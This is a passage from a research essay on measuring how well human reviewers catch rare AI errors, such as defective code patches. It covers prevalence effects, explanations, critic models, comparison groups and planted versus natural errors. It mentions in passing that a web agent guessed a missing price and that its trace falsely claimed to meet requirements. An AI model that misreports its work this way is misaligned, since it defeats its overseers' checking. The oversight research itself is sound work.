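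The conclusion about the explanations changes too. They raise the catch rate by about the same amount at both prevalences, 14 or 15 points, but they raise the false alarm rate by 5 points when defects are common and 2 points when they are rare. From the reweighted results, the researcher would conclude that explanations are worth using only if a missed defect is more than 34 times as bad as a false alarm, but the correct figure is 13.

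If d′ really is stable, a partial remedy is to estimate d′ from the study with many defects and the false-alarm rate from ordinary work. Ordinary work has plenty of sound patches, and at 1% prevalence nearly every rejection is a false alarm. For reviewers without explanations, a 5% false-alarm rate has a z-value of −1.64, and adding the d′ of 1.12 gives −0.52, or a catch rate of 30%. For reviewers with explanations, about 600 unselected patches would be enough to estimate a 7% false-alarm rate to within two points, setting aside differences between reviewers. Measuring the catch rate directly takes 16,000 patches per group. If reviewers read less carefully when defects are rare, this method will overestimate how many they catch.

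### Feedback that doesn't match the work

A researcher can also change people's thresholds without changing the outputs they judge. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, did this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blast cells, which are cancerous. Two-thirds of the pictures were the real work. Blast cells appeared in 20% of these, and participants received no feedback on them. The rest were test pictures, mixed in at random, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the test pictures for some groups and in 50% for others.

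With 20%, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the real work and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other pictures. With 50%, they missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms, although the real work had the same prevalence in both cases.

Feedback may not explain the whole change. Since a third of all pictures were test pictures, the groups with balanced feedback saw blast cells 30% of the time overall instead of 20%. Prizes also depended only on the test pictures, which participants couldn't identify beforehand, so anyone trying to win had a reason to treat every picture as if it had an even chance of showing a blast cell.

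Epping and colleagues advise organizations to use separate items for measuring performance and for training people. Positives should be as common in the measurement items as in the real work, but they can be more common in the training items if misses have serious consequences. In a study of explanations, a practice round with many defects and full feedback would have a similar effect to the balanced test pictures. It could raise the catch rate in every group and make explanations look less necessary than they are.

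Some groups gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, which could be corrected afterwards. The researchers averaged nine people's estimates for each picture and adjusted them using the test pictures. With 20% feedback, the final method missed about 9% of blast cells with about 3% false alarms, while combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Adjusting each person's estimates separately had raised individual miss rates to around 60%, and only adjusting the averages as well fixed this. This is another reason to ask patch reviewers for ratings as well as decisions.

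### When a majority vote makes it worse

Whether adding reviewers reduces missed errors depends on how the team combines their decisions. Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which students classified the same kind of cells. When 10% of the pictures showed blast cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven people missed more. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about a target, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

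Reviewers in the patch example miss 70% of defects, so they would fare worse. If three of them judged each patch independently and the majority decided, they would catch only 22%, with false alarms below 1%. If the team rejected every patch that at least one of the three rejected, they would catch 66%, with 14% false alarms. Real reviewers tend to miss the same defects, so either rule would change the catch rate less than it would if their judgments were independent. Shared errors also affect ground truth, since experts who label unselected patches by majority vote may agree that a defective patch is sound because they all expected it to be.

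### Errors seen earlier in the session

People also learn about a model from its mistakes. In a preregistered experiment, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams did not significantly affect the bids.

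At the demonstration's success rate, the tool would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only six cents, which suggests that people adjusted too little, although success also depended on the prompts they wrote themselves. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, and people who use a tool less don't necessarily check it better. Still, the result is a reason to give every group the same practice examples before a study begins. If the group with explanations happened to see more failures, its members might review more suspiciously for that reason alone.

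### Choosing a prevalence

The most realistic design keeps errors as rare as they are in ordinary use and shows each reviewer only one or two. The mammogram study made this practical by drawing its healthy cases from the hospital's normal work. A software team could similarly add known defects to its normal reviews. A reviewer who handles 20 patches a day sees 200 in two weeks, about two of them defective. Adding one known defect every two weeks raises the share of defective patches from 1% to 1.5%, and each reviewer will have judged eight known defects after 16 weeks. This adds little reviewing time, but the team has to wait four months for results, and reviewers may compare notes.

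A long run of correct outputs followed by a single error, as in the flight simulator experiment, imitates a trusted model's first failure. This design is a good test of whether reviewers still read explanations after weeks of finding nothing wrong. But it needs many participants, and a session of an hour or two can't reproduce habits formed over several months.

Using several prevalence levels, such as 5%, 15% and 50%, shows how quickly behavior changes as errors become rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport security and found that detection varied logarithmically with how often an item appeared. If patches follow a similar pattern, and it continues below 5%, the fall in the catch rate from 15% to 5% gives a rough idea of the rate at 1%.

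Each reviewer should normally work at one error rate, because habits from one session persist into the next. In the road-hazard experiment with 1% and 10% hazards, people who did the 10% session first shifted their threshold by 0.63 between sessions, while people who did the 1% session first shifted theirs by 0.26. The sessions were on different days, so a short break is unlikely to prevent this carryover.

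What researchers tell reviewers about how often errors appear should match what reviewers see. Telling them that errors are rare while making them common would save a great deal of work, but reviewers who find three defects in the first ten patches will stop believing it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* also notes that expectations affect search differently when they come from instructions than when people form them from experience. A study with 20% defects can truthfully say that the researchers selected these patches and that about one in five is defective. Reviewers will then behave as they do at 20%, which the researcher can report, rather than in some unknown way between how they behave at 1% and at 20%.

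The amount of feedback needs as much thought as the prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies with none. In the road-hazard experiments, low prevalence had almost no effect on misses when there was no feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift even reverses, and people count more things as targets as targets become rare. A reviewer might similarly start rejecting harmless oddities after a long run of clean patches.

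This makes withholding feedback attractive when a study has many defects, because reviewers' thresholds will depend less on the artificial prevalence. In ordinary review, though, reviewers do get feedback, and they hear about their false alarms far more often than their misses. A developer whose sound patch is rejected will usually object within hours, while a defect that a reviewer accepted may cause no trouble for months. This imbalance encourages reviewers to accept patches. A study that runs for weeks inside a team will include this feedback automatically. In a short study, it is simplest to give no feedback and compare the false-alarm rate with the rate in ordinary work.

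Researchers have had little success removing the prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by scattering extra trials with known targets and feedback through a letter search. This reduced misses without changing the decision threshold, but mainly for the kind of target in the extra trials. Practice patches that all have boundary errors might likewise help reviewers notice boundary errors but not missing permission checks.

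### Does the benefit of an explanation depend on prevalence?

The effect of an explanation likely depends on how often errors appear. When defects are rare, most of a critic's warnings are false, and reviewers may stop reading them even though the critic has not gotten worse. A rationale could do more harm when errors are rare, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the model is more likely to accept its argument without checking.

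*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested such a dependence directly. In a simulation, 193 people chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions, with advice from an automated aid. The advice was correct on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. In each group, half saw a basic explanation of the advice, and the other half also saw how the aid had calculated its scores.

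The fuller explanation eliminated the extra rejections of good advice that came with the less reliable aid, but it did not offset the tendency to accept bad advice from the more reliable one. A study with only the 65% aid would have found a real benefit and missed this acceptance of bad advice, which is the problem that matters most when a model is usually right. But the 90% aid gave wrong information on only about 12 missions per person, and on some of those its recommendation was still correct, so there was less evidence about rare errors. Everyone received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the basic version helped.

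The same design works for patches, with four groups of reviewers who see either rare or common defects, with or without explanations. All four groups should judge the same defective patches, with only the number of sound patches around them differing. Reviewers in the common-defect groups will also see more defects and get more practice. Kosovicheva and colleagues dealt with this by repeating their analysis with only the first 40 clips of the 50% session, which contained about as many hazards as the entire 4% session. The miss rate was 18.9%, almost the same as before, so practice didn't explain the difference.

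The researcher calculates how much larger the gain from explanations is when defects are common than when they are rare. This is a difference between two differences, which is hard to measure precisely. If explanations raise the catch rate by 15 points when defects are common and not at all when they are rare, each group needs about 300 independent judgments of defects for 80% power, compared with 160 per group in the basic study. If the gain is still 7.5 points when defects are rare, each group needs about 1,200.

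If 5% of patches are defective, getting 300 judgments of defective patches means reviewing 6,000 patches in each of the two groups with rare defects. Adding known defects to ordinary work would require far fewer extra reviews. If each group had 40 reviewers who each judged eight known defects over 16 weeks, it would provide 320 judgments, and the two groups together would do only 640 extra reviews. The groups with common defects would then have to work in the same setting, with the same deadlines and tools, or the comparison would mix the effect of prevalence with that of the workplace.

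The catch rate alone can't show why the gain from explanations changes with prevalence. If reviewers demand so much evidence that they reject almost nothing, explanations will barely raise the catch rate even if they improve d′ as much as ever. Once the regression model for defective and sound patches includes prevalence, one term estimates whether the explanations' effect on discrimination depends on prevalence, and another estimates whether their effect on the general readiness to reject does. Clearer instructions about when to reject may help if readiness has changed. If explanations improve discrimination less when defects are rare, reviewers are probably either skipping them or trusting them less, and recording how long they keep each explanation open can help to tell which.

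## Choosing the comparison groups and the explanations

The benefit a study finds also depends on what the reviewers without explanations get instead. In the example, explanations raise the catch rate by 15 points. Those points include the effect of what the explanations say, but also the effects of spending longer on each patch and of getting a nudge to be suspicious. More comparison groups can separate these effects. Here are invented results for five groups that judge the same patches:

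| Reviewers see | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |
| The patch, with extra time | 33% | 5% | 1.20 |
| The patch and uninformative text | 36% | 7% | 1.12 |
| The patch and a confidence score | 38% | 6% | 1.25 |
| The patch and an explanation | 45% | 7% | 1.35 |

Extra time alone raises the catch rate by only 3 points. Uninformative text makes reviewers warier, so they catch more defects and raise more false alarms, but they get no better at telling defective patches from sound ones. Only the 9 points between uninformative text and a real explanation come from the explanation's content. Finding out why explanations help takes much more data than finding out whether they do, because detecting the rise from 36% to 45% requires about 460 independent judgments of defects per group, compared with 160 for the full rise from 30% to 45%.

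### The benefit of seeing a good answer

Many experiments compare people who have an AI's help with people who work alone. This comparison can't isolate the effect of an explanation, because the people who get the explanation also get the AI's answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) listed eight earlier experiments in which people did better with an AI that explained itself. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI scored 87.0%. Someone who copied the AI on a random two-thirds of the reviews and tossed a coin for the rest would have scored about 75%.

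The remedy is to include a group that sees the AI's answer with no explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made this comparison within the same people, giving 27 students visual puzzles with a missing panel. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. The published percentages imply that, in the 98 cases where the AI was wrong and had disagreed with the student's first answer, students had the right answer in 33 before the explanation and in 33 after it.

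Revealing information in stages requires few participants, but people may stick with an answer they have already given, and each stage gives them more time to think. Separate groups with equal time limits avoid both problems. A researcher who uses stages should give some participants a second look with no new information.

A patch is the model's answer, so the reviewers in the example who see only the patch are an answer-only group. To work without the model, they would have to write the patch themselves. It's worth having a few of them do this on a sample of issues to measure how far the model outperforms its reviewers.

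### Uninformative text, equal time and confidence scores

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) uses the term "placebo-controlled" for studies that compare a sham with a working system. In a patch study, the sham could be a text of the usual length and tone that restates the issue and lists the files the patch changes, without any claim about whether the patch works. Such a text is hard to get right because the list may give reviewers some useful information by helping them find their way around the patch, and reviewers may think less of the model if the text reads like padding. A short pilot can check for both problems by asking people how useful the text is and how competent its author seems.

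Reading an explanation also takes time. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), clinicians spent 36.0 seconds on each chest X-ray with only the AI's advice and 42.8 seconds when they also had a written explanation. A researcher can give every group the same time per patch or the same total time for a set of patches. Equalizing the total is closer to real work, since reviewers can save time on easy patches and use it on harder ones. People don't always use all the time they get, so the software should still record how long they take.

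A confidence score takes a second to read. If it helps people catch errors as well as three paragraphs of explanation do, a team has little reason to show the explanation. But a score doesn't help people catch errors that the model makes confidently, so an explanation could help most with those.

Few teams have the resources to run all five groups. For most studies of patches, the best choice is three groups with the same time limit: patch only, uninformative text, and explanation.

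### Leaving the person out

Two other comparisons need no reviewers. One is the deference baseline, the score from accepting every output, and the other is an AI critic that decides alone. For example, the critic that read 10,000 patches flagged 60 of the 100 defective ones and 940 of the 9,900 sound ones. If the team rejected every flagged patch, the catch rate would be 60% and the false-alarm rate 9.5%, for a d′ of 1.56. Reviewers who read the critic's comments reach only 1.35. They catch nine defects that the critic missed, but they dismiss 24 of its 60 correct warnings.

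Without the reviewers, the team would catch 15 more defects and raise about 250 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a defect is worse than raising about 16 false alarms, even before counting the reviewers' time. A researcher who left out this comparison would correctly report that explanations raise the catch rate by half, but would not learn that the critic catches more defects alone.

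Something similar can happen with experts. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI. Knowing the patient's context did improve the radiologists' performance, which suggests that people are most useful when they know something the model doesn't.

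### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning. They compare a good explanation to the solution of an NP-complete problem, which may take exponential time to find but only polynomial time to check.

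Most explanations in the reviewed research don't work this way. The most common kind shows which words or data influenced the model, for instance by highlighting "delicious" in a restaurant review that the model judged positive. This shows people why the model reached its answer, but not whether the answer is right. If the highlighting matches what they expected, it reassures them, and if it doesn't, they can often explain the mismatch away.

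As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons. They count five in which people and AI together, helped by explanations, outperformed either alone, and they judge that the explanations in all five allowed verification. The pattern is suggestive, but at least two of the five are doubtful. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Another of the five, a trivia experiment, had earlier been listed by Bansal and colleagues, a team that included Fok and Weld, among eight in which the AI did better alone. Knowing that an explanation helped also makes it easier to see it as verifiable. It would be fairer to rate verifiability beforehand, for example by timing how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation.

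For patches, the argument is a reason to prefer critiques to rationales. A critique can prove that a patch is defective by giving one failing input, whereas proving that a patch is sound requires showing that it works on every input. Even an accurate rationale for a sound patch may therefore leave the reviewer with almost all of the checking to do. Reviewers will nearly always be in this situation when 99% of patches are sound.

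### An early test with people as good as the AI

To test explanations fairly, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. After screening, each group had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted scored 88%.

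The person and the AI together did better than either alone, but the confidence score was enough to achieve this. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The exception was the book reviews, where highlighting improved accuracy on the AI's errors by 5%, perhaps because most people could recognize those errors unaided.

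The conditions were very different from the patch example. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews and 35% of the logic questions. It was no more accurate than the people checking it, and they learned the correct answer after every item.

### Evidence within reach

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing verifiability. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking sites, with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two source documents they could open on the same screen. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a control group read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty.

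Treating "do more research" as a rejection gives these results:

| Explanation | Rejected wrong verdicts | Rejected right verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the verdict | 64.5% | 27.2% | 0.98 |
| Gives reasons for the verdict | 60.5% | 23.9% | 0.98 |
| Gives reasons for the certainty | 67.9% | 28.6% | 1.03 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, and the d′ values are almost the same. Access to the documents may be the reason. Participants in the control group were more likely to open all of the documents (83%) than those given real explanations (55% and 57%), so reading an explanation seems to have replaced some of the checking. This fits the view that people need a way to verify an answer, and that a summary adds little once they have one. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the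 documents helped.

Convenience probably matters too. Warren and colleagues note that only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that put the evidence behind links to other websites. A patch study should show the failing input next to the critique, with a button that runs the input, and record who presses the button.

Half of the verdicts in this experiment were wrong, so errors were not rare. Participants also did not depend much on the model. In a pilot that asked whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question.

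### Better recovery from wrong exam answers

The most encouraging result for explanations comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. Each group of 20 students saw the answers in a different form.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
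|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students both to follow its right answers and to correct its wrong ones, so they did more than raise or lower students' trust in the AI. One possible reason is that ChatGPT-5 was instructed to write a sentence or two about each of the four options. Students could read about the correct option even when the AI had chosen another one, which they couldn't do with a rationale for only the chosen answer.

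The type of task may also matter. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, people who read an AI's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group that had help, although the differences were not significant. Verbal explanations may be harder to check on visual puzzles because students have to translate the words back into a picture, whereas on a logic question they can compare the argument with the question's wording.

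The LSAT result is based on only four wrong AI answers. Students who saw the AI's explanations corrected them 38 times out of 80, while students who saw only the answers did so 22 times out of 80. If the benefit of explanations varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about −5 to 45 points. The paper also gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

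The AI in this experiment was wrong 40% of the time, far more often than the model in the patch example. If it had been right on 99% of the questions and students had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 62% with the answer alone and 89% with the AI's explanations. Both scores are below the 99% they would have got by copying the AI's answers. The experiment had no group of students working without the AI, so we can't tell how much better the AI was than the students.

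### Faster checking without more catches

An AI agent that browses the web produces a long record of its actions, called a trace, and checking it can take as long as doing the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how to present traces, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first, participants used an ordinary trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the answer was wrong in ten of the twelve completed attempts. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it guessed, and only three participants noticed.

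The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work. Participants identified 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted wrong results often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the price there.

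For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and compared this design with the ordinary trace. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new design and 72.9% with the old one. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each design, and that accuracy was lower with the old one only because of two false alarms. Participants found errors faster with the new design, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their answer with the new design (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

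A possible cause is that the checklist could repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent falsely stated in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick next to that requirement.

The third study used real errors made by an agent running on GPT-5, which is an advantage over planted errors. It was otherwise far from the rare-error case, because half of the results were wrong and participants could use a browser to do the tasks themselves. It also had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a useful improvement in the catch rate.

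### Near misses

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied people reporting illegal posts on a simulated social network. The 450 participants in Germany each saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the legal provision that an illegal post violated. One group saw a provision suggested by the AI, with a short rationale. Another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected, and a third had no AI help. For each person with AI help, the researchers made the AI wrong about one of the two illegal posts.

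When the AI was wrong, 46% of people shown the suggestion and rationale chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those shown arguments on both sides. When the AI was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. People shown arguments on both sides took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204.

Each wrong suggestion was a closely related provision, an overly broad one, or an irrelevant one. The researchers call a closely related provision a near miss, such as public incitement to crime instead of hate speech. Near misses reduced accuracy the most, and the advantage of two-sided arguments was much larger for them than for irrelevant suggestions.

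This matters for rare errors because a good model probably no longer makes obvious mistakes, and many of its remaining mistakes will be nearly correct answers. A study that plants obvious errors could therefore underestimate both the harm of a one-sided rationale and the benefit of presenting the opposing argument.

However, only one of the two AI-assisted groups saw a highlighted suggestion, so part of the 28-point gap may come from removing the recommendation rather than from the difference in arguments. A group with a suggestion but no rationale would have helped separate the two effects. The accuracy analyses also compare only the groups with AI help, so they don't show how far the AI outperformed people working alone. Participants were probably not experts in criminal law, so they resembled weaker reviewers. But the AI was wrong about half of the illegal posts, and the errors were planted.

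### When the explanation is right and the answer is wrong

Earlier, a rationale for a patch claimed that it checks for an empty list before reading from the list. That can be perfectly true while the program still crashes when there is no list at all. An explanation's correctness is therefore a separate variable from the correctness of the output, and Kayser and colleagues measured it that way. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dividing the explanations into a better and a worse half gives four combinations:

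| | AI's answer is wrong | AI's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation is more correct | Misleading | Convincing |

The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the AI, or with both.

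Written explanations did the most harm when they were largely correct and the advice was wrong. In these cases, clinicians agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points more often than without an explanation. Across all cases with wrong advice, they were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap together. Yet they ranked the text-only AI highest on average, so a researcher who chose the explanation by clinicians' preference would have picked the riskiest one. They also believed the text-only AI was more accurate than the heatmap version, although all the versions were equally accurate.

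Morrison and colleagues (2024) also varied the correctness of explanations in an earlier bird-identification experiment. According to Kayser and colleagues, the study classed explanations only as correct or incorrect, and only where the AI's answer was right. It therefore couldn't examine misleading explanations, which matter most for missed errors.

In the X-ray experiment, 30% of the advice was wrong. The AI was a moderately good model, and the researchers selected its cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality. The results show how a misleading explanation affects a clinician, but not how often a very good model produces one. When a very good model errs, its explanations may often be misleading, because most of what it writes about a defective patch will be true.

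In a patch study, experts can rate each explanation sentence by sentence and record whether any false statement concerns the defect itself. Researchers can then estimate the effect of explanations separately for misleading and revealing cases. To predict the overall benefit, they have to weight those estimates by how often each kind of case occurs in ordinary use.

### Saying who made the error

People may treat the same mistake differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this experimentally in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, June 2026). They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10 and said that either a colleague or an AI had graded it. The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, and in the lenient version the student had one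 right and deserved 2. The teachers had a list of which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair grade by counting.

In the harsh version, the teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points when the label named a colleague and 1.58 points when it named an AI. A regression estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference. The teachers generally rated the AI grader less favorably than the human one but corrected its harsh grades less, which is another reason to measure decisions instead of opinions.

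The experiment is informative about labels but only loosely related to rare errors. Each teacher judged one grade, as in a single-failure study, but without first seeing a run of correct grades that would build trust. Because every grade was wrong, the experiment could not measure false alarms, and a teacher who would change any grade on principle would have looked vigilant. The teachers were also fully able to check the grade, and neither grader gave an explanation.

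The comparison source can be a non-AI tool instead of a colleague. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish doctors a diagnostic signal for urinary tract infections and presented it as either an AI prediction or the result of a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy. The doctors made their decisions before and after seeing the signal. A patch study could attribute the same warning about a missing permission check to either "an AI reviewer" or "an automated code scanner".

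Warnings about the AI can also affect what people report. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received information about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. These self-reports don't show that participants caught the errors, but the difference is large enough that every group in a study should get the same warning.

Unless the study is testing the label, the researcher should truthfully tell every group that a model wrote the patch, and should give the explanation the label it would have in ordinary use. To test whether a label changes the benefit of an explanation, the researcher needs four groups: each of the two labels with and without an explanation. If the alternative label is false, the researcher should tell reviewers the truth at the end.

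## Testing whether gains carry over to natural errors

Good comparison groups show whether explanations help with the errors in a study. They can't show whether the same explanations help with the mistakes a model makes in ordinary use. A gain on planted or selected errors transfers if it also appears on natural ones, but that can mean that the ranking of methods stays the same, that the effect has the same direction, or that it has the same size. Invented results for two kinds of explanation show why the distinction matters:

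| Explanation | Gain in catch rate, planted defects | Gain in catch rate, natural defects |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | 25 points | 15 points |
| Rationale | 10 points | −5 points |

Critiques beat rationales on both planted and natural defects, so their ranking carries over. Critiques help reviewers catch both kinds, whereas rationales help them catch planted defects but make them miss natural ones. For both critiques and rationales, the size of the effect on planted defects does not carry over to natural ones.

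A team that has already decided to show explanations only needs the ranking of formats to carry over to natural errors, but a team deciding whether to show them at all needs to know whether they help and roughly how much. If critiques raise the false-alarm rate by two points, the 25-point gain measured on planted errors makes them worthwhile when a missed defect is more than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. With the true gain of 15 points on natural errors, that threshold rises to 13. A team that considers a missed defect 10 times as bad would adopt critiques based on the planted-error result and end up worse off.

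Planted defects can have a higher catch rate than natural ones and still give the right gain, provided explanations help equally with both. But even if reviewers find both kinds equally hard without explanations, explanations may help with only one.

### How planted and natural errors differ

Planted errors can differ in type from natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten per paper. AI reviewers found the original planted errors so easily that the benchmark was useless, and making harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. An omission is hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. The equivalent in code is a missing permission check, and a researcher who plants defects only by altering existing lines will not produce this type of error.

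Where an error is inserted also affects how easily it is detected. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had language models insert contradictions into 257 AI conference papers. When a model rewrote randomly chosen passages, it sometimes contradicted a claim in the abstract and other times a minor technical detail. The researchers therefore mapped how the statements in each paper supported its main claims, and found that AI reviewers detected fewer contradictions the further these were from a main claim. Human raters checked 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% didn't fit with the neighboring sentences, which a reader could notice without understanding the error.

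Planted errors can be more or less subtle than natural ones. A program that swaps one symbol for another often makes errors that are easy to spot, while a contractor told to hide a bug may write one that is harder to find than most of the model's own. The explanations can also differ, since a model may explain a mistake it didn't make differently from its own.

The hardest difference to remove between planted and natural errors is how they relate to the critic's blind spots. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to notice errors planted in step-by-step multiplication. For one model, gemma-3, the program that planted the errors could exactly reproduce 99% of a sample of natural errors, given 10,000 attempts at each. After training, the model flagged 83% of planted errors but only 20%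 of natural ones, which came from a version of the same model trained on correct work. The researchers conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way that planted ones don't, even when the wrong digits are identical. The models were very small and no people took part, but the result suggests that a critic trained on planted errors may miss natural errors of the same types.

### Flawed summaries and their critiques

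*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment with both kinds of error. Contractors read a summary of one aspect of a text and wrote down as many faults as they could find. Half of them also saw eight critiques by a model, which they could adopt or edit. The summaries came from the model that wrote the critiques, a person doing the task honestly, and a person trying to mislead. Six contractors worked on each question, so that each of the three summaries was checked once with critiques and once without.

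The writers of the misleading summaries aimed for severe flaws that would take readers a long time to find, and recorded what each flaw was. Contractors found the recorded flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. If the published margins of 5 points are standard errors, as in the paper's graphs, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 32 points. The summary writers also judged whether each criticism was valid, and accepted 73% of those from unaided contractors and 71% of those from assisted ones, so the critiques didn't noticeably increase the share of invalid criticisms.

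Nobody had a record of the flaws in the model's own summaries. Unaided contractors criticized 54% of these summaries and assisted contractors criticized 78%, while the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with assistance. If the additional criticisms were right, assistance helped here too, as it did with planted flaws. But Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look the same as a good critique of a poor one, and that some criticisms were nitpicks. The 24-point rise therefore doesn't measure a gain in the catch rate, and comparing it with the 18-point gain on planted flaws can't show whether assistance helped as much with natural errors.

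### What CriticGPT was tested on

McAleese and colleagues went further with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticize code. Their contractors planted bugs according to three rules:

1. Edit an answer written by ChatGPT so that it contains a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug as if you had caught it in code review.
3. Check that an AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.

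The researchers didn't strictly enforce the last rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler and selected for ones that a critic sometimes overlooked. The rule therefore makes planted errors harder to catch, at least for critics similar to the one the contractors used, whereas the usual worry is that they are too easy.

The natural bugs came from ordinary ChatGPT training data. In each case a rater had given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

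| | Inserted bugs | Human-detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the bug | A contractor | ChatGPT |
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Main measure | Does the critique name the known bug? | Does the critique cover every severe problem? |

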